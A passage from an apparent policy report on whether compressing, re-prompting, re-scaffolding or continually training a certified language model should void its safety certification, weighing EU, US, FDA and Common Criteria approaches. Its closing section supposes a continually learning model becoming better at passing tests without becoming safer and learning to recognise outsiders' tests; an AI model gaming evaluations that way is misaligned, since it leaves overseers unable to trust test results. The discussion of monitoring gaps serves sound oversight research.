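The benchmarks in the second condition measure capabilities, not refusals. That makes sense for a weaker model, since a model with less knowledge of pathogens can do less harm. But comparisons under this appendix are between single versions, so a provider could compare a 4-bit copy with its 16-bit original. The copy would probably score the same or slightly lower on capabilities and pass. Kadadekar's tests show that a capability score can't replace a refusal test, although the builds that kept their quality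 but lost refusals were small open models far below the Code's level.

The third condition would have to catch such a loss, but it refers to "known" differences, and a provider that hasn't compared refusals may not know of any. The Code does tell providers to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and the published evidence on quantization might count as reasonable grounds for concern, but a direct requirement to compare refusals would be clearer.

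If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it had skipped. During that time, the second model can stay on the market based on the old comparison, unless other parts of the Code require the provider to act sooner.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

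Pacchiardi and colleagues propose judging a modified model by how differently it behaves rather than by how much computation the modification took, and they describe two ways to measure this directly. The Joint Research Centre published their study as outside advice, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

The first method compares capability profiles. Evaluators test each model on tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate its level in four broad areas of ability. They then add up the differences:

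*d* = |*o*₁ − *a*₁| + |*o*₂ − *a*₂| + |*o*₃ − *a*₃| + |*o*₄ − *a*₄|

where *o* stands for the original model's levels and *a* for the altered model's. Suppose one update lowers the first ability by 0.3 and a later update lowers the second by 0.3. The distance from the original is then 0.6. If evaluators looked only at the largest single difference, they would get 0.3 after both the first and the second update and miss the drift. The researchers prefer the sum for this reason.

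The second method compares answers to individual questions, using a statistic called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement). Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so CAPA measures how far their agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

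The study applies CAPA to multiple-choice questions, but the arithmetic also works for harmful requests if refusing counts as the right answer. Suppose two versions each refuse 97 of 100 requests. If each complies with a different three, they agree on 94 requests, so *A* is 0.94. Chance alone would give 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, so κ is about −0.03. If two of the three are the same, *A* is 0.98 and κ is about 0.66. Each version's refusal rate is 97 percent in both cases, so CAPA can detect flips between refusing and complying that don't change the rate.

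CAPA can also use the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final answer. The researchers recommend this version because it captures more information, but it makes a threshold harder to set. A model that gave the right option a probability of 80 percent on every question, and divided the rest equally among the others, would score 0 against an exact copy of itself, because its observed agreement is exactly what the formula expects from independent models. A regulator who treated every model scoring below, say, 0.5 as new would therefore classify an unchanged model as new. The regulator would have to use the original's score against itself as the baseline.

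Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for legal purposes because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. Capability profiles are the less useful choice for deciding whether a safety result carries over, because two versions can have identical abilities but refuse very different requests. They recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave that for future work.

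Because direct measurement takes effort, the study also considers proxies: the cost of the modification, the computation, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change. The researchers mark all of these except strength as inapplicable to quantization, which is another reason to doubt that quantization could ever trigger the one-third rule.

One proposed experiment would test whether bit count is a good proxy for how much quantization changes a model's capabilities. Evaluators would quantize several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how much each capability profile changes, and set a limit on the number of bits only if bit count reliably predicts the change. This might work for capabilities, but it looks much less promising for refusals, since Kaya found that rounding errors of the same size could raise or lower compliance depending on their exact pattern.

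The study excludes prompts, scaffolds and sampling methods because they alter the system around a model rather than the model itself. It also treats changes in how the hardware performs the calculations, such as a different batch size, as harmless if the results are identical, but on ordinary serving software the results often differ.

Neither method comes with a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard choosing one as a legal and policy decision and say it would benefit from data they didn't have. One useful figure would be the number of existing models that each possible threshold would classify as new.

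### Rules in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations from any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new such model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

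SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it decides when a modification is large enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change and reach different conclusions while both following their own rules. Customers can read those rules in advance, but they may not be able to read the conditions in a European Model Report.

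New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 after the governor and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, so developers are likely to face much the same question there.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines apply to companies and do not determine when a changed model needs another audit.

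Most of these rules turn on a word that nobody has tied to a measurement:

| Rule | Deciding words | Who judges first | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | compliance "is affected" | The provider, or whoever makes the change | None |
| Commission guidelines, downstream changes to models | "significant change" | The modifier | One third of the original training computation |
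| Code of Practice, report updates | "materially" changed or undermined | The provider | None |
| Code of Practice, similar models | "negligible margin of error" | The provider | None |
| SB 53 | "substantially modified" | The developer | None |

Only one of these rules sets a numerical threshold, and most configuration changes can't reach it. Under the others, the company that made the change judges first whether it was large, often before any regulator or customer knows about it. If compression lowered the office assistant's refusal rate from 97 to 92 percent, the assistant would fail to refuse 8 harmful requests in 100 instead of 3, yet the vendor could call the change insignificant without contradicting any figure in these rules.

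## Which changes should void a certification

A vendor that compresses a certified model or rewrites its system prompt needs to know whether the certificate still counts. Certification here means any formal reliance on a test result, from a legal assessment to a company's own decision to release. Regulators, auditors and researchers have proposed four kinds of rule:

- Any change voids the certificate until someone tests the new configuration.
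- The certificate covers a range of settings that the vendor declared in advance.
- A change voids the certificate only if it undermines the reasons for the original decision.
- Continuous monitoring replaces the one-off certificate.

### Test every configuration

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the exact build that evaluators tested, and that naming the deployed configuration is a small and cheap thing to ask. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of software and hardware, starts from the same position. A certificate for version 1.0 of a product doesn't cover version 1.0.1, as the scheme's users' forum explains in CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?*

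Under this rule, nobody has to guess which changes are harmless. Such guesses would have been wrong about the quantized builds that lost most of their refusals and the instructions about tone that led to Grok's hateful posts.

A vendor can afford to test each configuration it sells, because it sells only one or two and each needs a few thousand responses, with a model doing most of the judging. The usual objection is that there are too many combinations, but the vendor doesn't need to test the ones it doesn't sell. Three precisions, five temperatures, four prompts, three scaffolds and a choice between retrieval and none make 360 configurations. Testing them all would take 756,000 responses at 2,100 prompts each, which is enough for a 2-point margin if 10 percent of labels flip.

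The strict rule is harder to apply to frequent changes. The office assistant's configuration changes whenever a customer saves a file, so the rule would void its certificate many times a day. Outside auditors couldn't keep up even with weekly prompt edits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, very roughly estimates that its lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The rule can work for a new build or scaffold if the vendor runs the test itself, but it needs an exception for changes that happen throughout the day.

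### Certify a range in advance

A regulator can accommodate frequent changes by approving them in advance. The EU's AI Act does this for systems that keep learning, through what *Update Opacity* (2026) calls an "allowed" envelope of updates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

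Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan is to retrain the software every year on scans from more hospitals and release a new version only if it catches at least 90 percent of strokes and correctly clears at least 85 percent of healthy patients. If the next version scores 92 and 83 percent, the company can't release it under the plan. The company doesn't need a new submission for a version that meets both thresholds, but it still has to test every version.

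Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of an earlier version of the guidance, shows that the manufacturer has to set these acceptance criteria in advance. It also describes a safeguard against gradual decline. A rival can get its device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market, but it has to compare its device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

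The main objection to a declared range is that it contains settings nobody tested. This matters least for temperature, which changes each token's probability gradually except very close to zero. Evaluators who had tested 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 could be fairly confident about 0.8. A range is much less suitable for precision, because Kaya's experiments with random rounding errors suggest that a good result for one 4-bit build is weak evidence about another. A range hardly makes sense for system prompts, since no prompt lies halfway between two others.

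Testing a random sample of configurations from the range can show that few would fail, but vendors don't choose configurations at random. If 60 random configurations all pass, the rule of three puts the share that would fail below about 5 percent. A vendor that gets complaints about refusals will look for the most permissive settings its certificate allows, and those are probably the most likely to fail. The FDA's approach handles this better because the manufacturer still tests each new version before release.

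Device plans are harder to apply to general-purpose models. The stroke software has one task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. In August 2026, the FDA asked whether its approach needs to change for devices built on generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the differences that concern the agency: these devices accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs, and change through their prompts, retrieval and guardrails as well as their models. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that the agency's discussion paper doesn't explain how to write the design requirements that acceptance criteria should come from.

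Many manufacturers also don't control the model inside their device. The FDA expects them to evaluate the finished device, and has asked how contracts and technical controls could help them detect a developer's updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency suggested that model developers could file confidential information with it for device makers to cite in their own submissions. The FDA is seeking comment on these ideas and has not adopted them as policy.

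A change plan therefore suits the office assistant better than the model underneath it. The vendor knows what the assistant is for and can set minimum scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. A developer whose model serves thousands of products would have to write criteria for uses it doesn't know about.

### Follow the reasons for the decision

Other proposals base the rule on the argument that justified the release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer might write such a rule. The developer carries out a full risk assessment before release and repeats it after any material change to the model's capabilities, tendencies, configurations or means of acting, or to the assumptions behind the release decision. In between, it runs lighter tests, for example after each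 round of further training or before the model gets new tools. Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice follows the same principle.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes comparing each new configuration with the previous one in a "living safety case". *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends targeted tests after minor changes to a robot, and a wider evaluation after changes to its core behaviour or physical authority.

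Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, turns the principle into a procedure. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the parts of the system it depends on, and how strongly. When one of those parts changes, a table determines what happens to the evidence:

| How strongly the evidence depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Re-test | Invalid |
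| Relevant | No effect | Review | Re-test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a re-test can support the existing approval until a deadline, but not a new decision. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim. Srivastava offers these as defaults, and nobody has tested whether they improve decisions.

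The obvious objection is that the company judges its own changes and, here, also writes the list of dependencies. Srivastava's list of parts includes the model, prompts, tools and retrieval sources, but not the sampling settings. Only changes to declared dependencies count, so a vendor who copied the list could raise the temperature from 0 to 0.8 without triggering even a review. A declaration can also be too strict. In the paper's invented example, a server blocks refunds above a limit whatever the model produces. The evidence for that safeguard still lists the model as a critical dependency, so a major model update invalidates the evidence.

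The best reply is to have someone other than the developer decide, as the Common Criteria do. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which sets out the scheme's rules for changed products, the developer writes an impact analysis and an evaluation authority decides whether the change is minor or major. After a minor change, the authority extends the certificate to the new version and publishes a short report. After a major one, independent evaluators test the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply. A 2024 revision replaced these rules, but *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, describes the same two routes.

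The scheme also covers the build-up of small changes, which Srivastava's procedure leaves out. Several minor changes can together count as a major one. IPA, the agency behind Japan's scheme, tells developers to check the total change since the original certification as well as the change since the last version. As another safeguard, the 2021 rules generally allow extensions for minor changes for up to two years, and CCDB's *Certificate Validity* (2021) sets a default life of five years for the certificate itself.

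A product can need a new assessment even when nothing in it has changed. If attackers have developed new methods, the certificate's owner can ask for a re-assessment against those methods. Language models need something similar, because a jailbreak discovered after the test can make an old refusal rate misleading.

The comparison with security products does not hold for the impact analysis. Under the 2021 rules, a change outside the certified product is probably minor if the interface between the product and the changed part stays the same. A new system prompt or document store leaves a model's interface unchanged but can still change what the model refuses. A firewall's developer can also use design documents to trace a change to the functions it affects, but nobody can trace a rounding error in a model's weights to the requests that the model will stop refusing.

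The Common Criteria rules state that there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, and that a small change can have far-reaching effects. For a language model, a credible impact analysis usually has to include an experiment. The vendor can start with a smaller test than full certification requires, but the rules still save less work than they first appear to.

### Monitor instead of certifying once

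*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way the model reaches users. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would lose its status or carry a warning until someone reviewed it. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, and training runs and releases as they happen. Software would monitor configurations and behaviour continuously.

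Only this approach can keep up with a document store that changes every hour. It still requires a definition of a material change, though, and by the proposal's own account, experts haven't agreed on what should trigger a new certification.

Monitoring also finds a problem only after users have encountered it. Suppose the office assistant's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 97 to 92 percent, and a perfect judge checks every reply. An alarm that goes off at eight or more failures in 130 harmful requests would detect the fall about 82 percent of the time, with a 4 percent chance of a false alarm. Over those 130 requests, the assistant would fail to refuse about ten, compared with about four at the old rate. A busier product would raise the alarm sooner, but only after the same number of failures.

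Six extra failures may be acceptable in return for quick updates if the requests are about petty fraud, but even one could be too many if they are about biological weapons. Supporters of monitoring can reply that it need not replace every test before release, and that a vendor can start with a few customers. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

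A monitor can also miss a failure completely if it watches the wrong thing. Srivastava recommends treating a lack of warnings from an unmonitored part of the system as an open question, never as evidence of safety.

### One certificate and five changes

Suppose a certificate covers the assistant's model at full precision and temperature zero, with one system prompt and no retrieval. The vendor then switches to a 4-bit version, raises the temperature to 0.8, rewrites the prompt, connects a document store and adds an agent scaffold.

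The certificate, read literally, covers a single configuration, so a declared-range rule would send back all five changes. To show how a range could help, the table uses a hypothetical case in which the vendor had declared precisions from 4 to 16 bits and temperatures from 0 to 1, and had agreed to test each new build itself. For the reasons-based rule, the table uses Srivastava's defaults. Temperature counts as a relevant dependency and everything else as critical. Changes to the document store and scaffold count as major, and the others as minor.

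| Change | Test every configuration | Declared range | Reasons for the decision | Monitoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | Test | Vendor's planned test, no new certificate | Re-test | Test only after an alarm |
| Temperature 0.8 | Test | No test | Review | Test only after an alarm |
| New system prompt | Test | Test, outside the range | Re-test | Test only after an alarm |
| Document store | Test | Test, outside the range | Old result invalid | Test only after an alarm |
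| Agent scaffold | Test | Test, outside the range | Old result invalid | Test only after an alarm |

All three rules that involve testing before release require a new test when the prompt, document store or scaffold changes. The experiments support this, because each of these changes has moved refusal rates by tens of percentage points in at least some models. They also support testing the 4-bit build, since neither its format nor its quality score reliably predicts its refusals.

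The only real disagreement is over temperature. Raising it often has little effect on the average harm rate but makes individual answers less predictable. A certificate for the average rate could therefore reasonably remain valid after the change, but not one guaranteeing that the model will keep refusing when a user asks fifty times.

The number of tests a vendor needs can depend on when it makes the changes. If it makes all five at once, a single test of the finished assistant satisfies even the strictest rule. If it makes one a month, it may need five tests. Testing the finished assistant also gives better evidence about it than five separate tests that each change one setting of the original model, because those could miss a failure that appears only when the changes are combined. For example, the 4-bit build might refuse harmful requests reliably in chat but not once its input contains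 a list of tools.

### Capability certificates and behaviour certificates

The table applies to certificates that describe typical behaviour, such as how often the assistant refuses. A certificate about dangerous capability instead puts an upper limit on risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that establishing that limit requires testing versions without safeguards.

If *S*(*c*) is the model's score on dangerous tasks under configuration *c*, and *C* is the set of configurations that testers tried, a new configuration *c′* stays within the tested limit when

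*S*(*c′*) ≤ max *S*(*c*), for *c* in *C*

Suppose the best configuration in the original test completed 38 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's limit for release is 50 percent. A 4-bit build that completes 36 percent does not void the capability certificate, even if it refuses half as often. A scaffold that raises the score to 55 percent does void it, whether or not the refusal rate changes. A score of 42 percent would exceed the tested maximum but not the limit, so the developer would need to revise the result but might not have to withdraw the model.

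The five changes therefore affect the two kinds of certificate differently:

| Change | Typical behaviour | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | Needs a test | Rarely matters, because compression seldom adds ability |
| Temperature 0.8 | Matters most for repeated requests | Matters if testers took only one answer per task |
| New system prompt | Needs a test | Matters if it gets better work from the model than the testers' prompts did |
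| Document store | Needs a test | Matters if the documents contain expertise that the model lacks |
| Agent scaffold | Needs a test | Matters if it is stronger than the testers' scaffold |

A capability certificate can survive many ordinary product changes, which makes it easier to maintain. But it can go out of date when an outsider builds a better scaffold. A re-assessment like the one in the Common Criteria would work well here if it considered new ways of getting more out of the model instead of new attacks.

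### Models that keep learning

Every rule except monitoring assumes that evaluators can test a fixed version, but a model that updates its weights as people use it has no fixed version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that passes its safety tests, goes into use, and then learns from every suggestion that programmers accept or reject. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

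When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object and say, usually truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns to refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

Small updates can add up here too. Suppose that on a dangerous request the refusing first token starts 3 logits ahead of the complying one, and each weekly update reduces that lead by 0.05. At temperature 1, the chance of compliance rises from 4.7 to 5.0 percent in the first week. It never rises by more than about 1.2 points in a week, but after a year it reaches 40 percent. If every test request behaved this way, a weekly comparison with the previous version that allowed a 2-point increase would pass all 52 updates, even if it measured the rates exactly.

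The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift from its evaluated state before it needs a new evaluation. This would catch the decline if each comparison used the version that evaluators originally tested. The Initiative also suggests keeping logs of what the model has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that handle safety, and giving regulators a live view of the model's behaviour. It says none of these ideas is fully developed.

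The FDA's change plans are a partial precedent because they can cover devices whose software updates the model automatically. Tests against the acceptance criteria would also have to run automatically and block any update that failed. Automating these tests is easier for software that analyzes brain scans than for an assistant that answers questions on almost any subject.

A model that learns from every interaction can also learn from continuous testing, and it might become better at passing the tests without becoming safer. A developer could avoid some of this by testing a frozen copy and then deleting it, but the live model could still learn to recognise tests that outsiders run.

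The Initiative hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check a model's internal refusal mechanisms after every update, which could take less work than testing thousands of prompts. Checking only the main internal direction for refusal would not be enough, because that direction stayed nearly intact in Kadadekar's quantized builds that had stopped refusing.

A harmful pattern in a model's weights is also harder to remove than a harmful document in a retrieval store, which the vendor can delete. Researchers can't yet remove such patterns reliably, so the safest remedy is to restore a saved copy of the model that passed its tests, though this discards everything useful the model has learned since.
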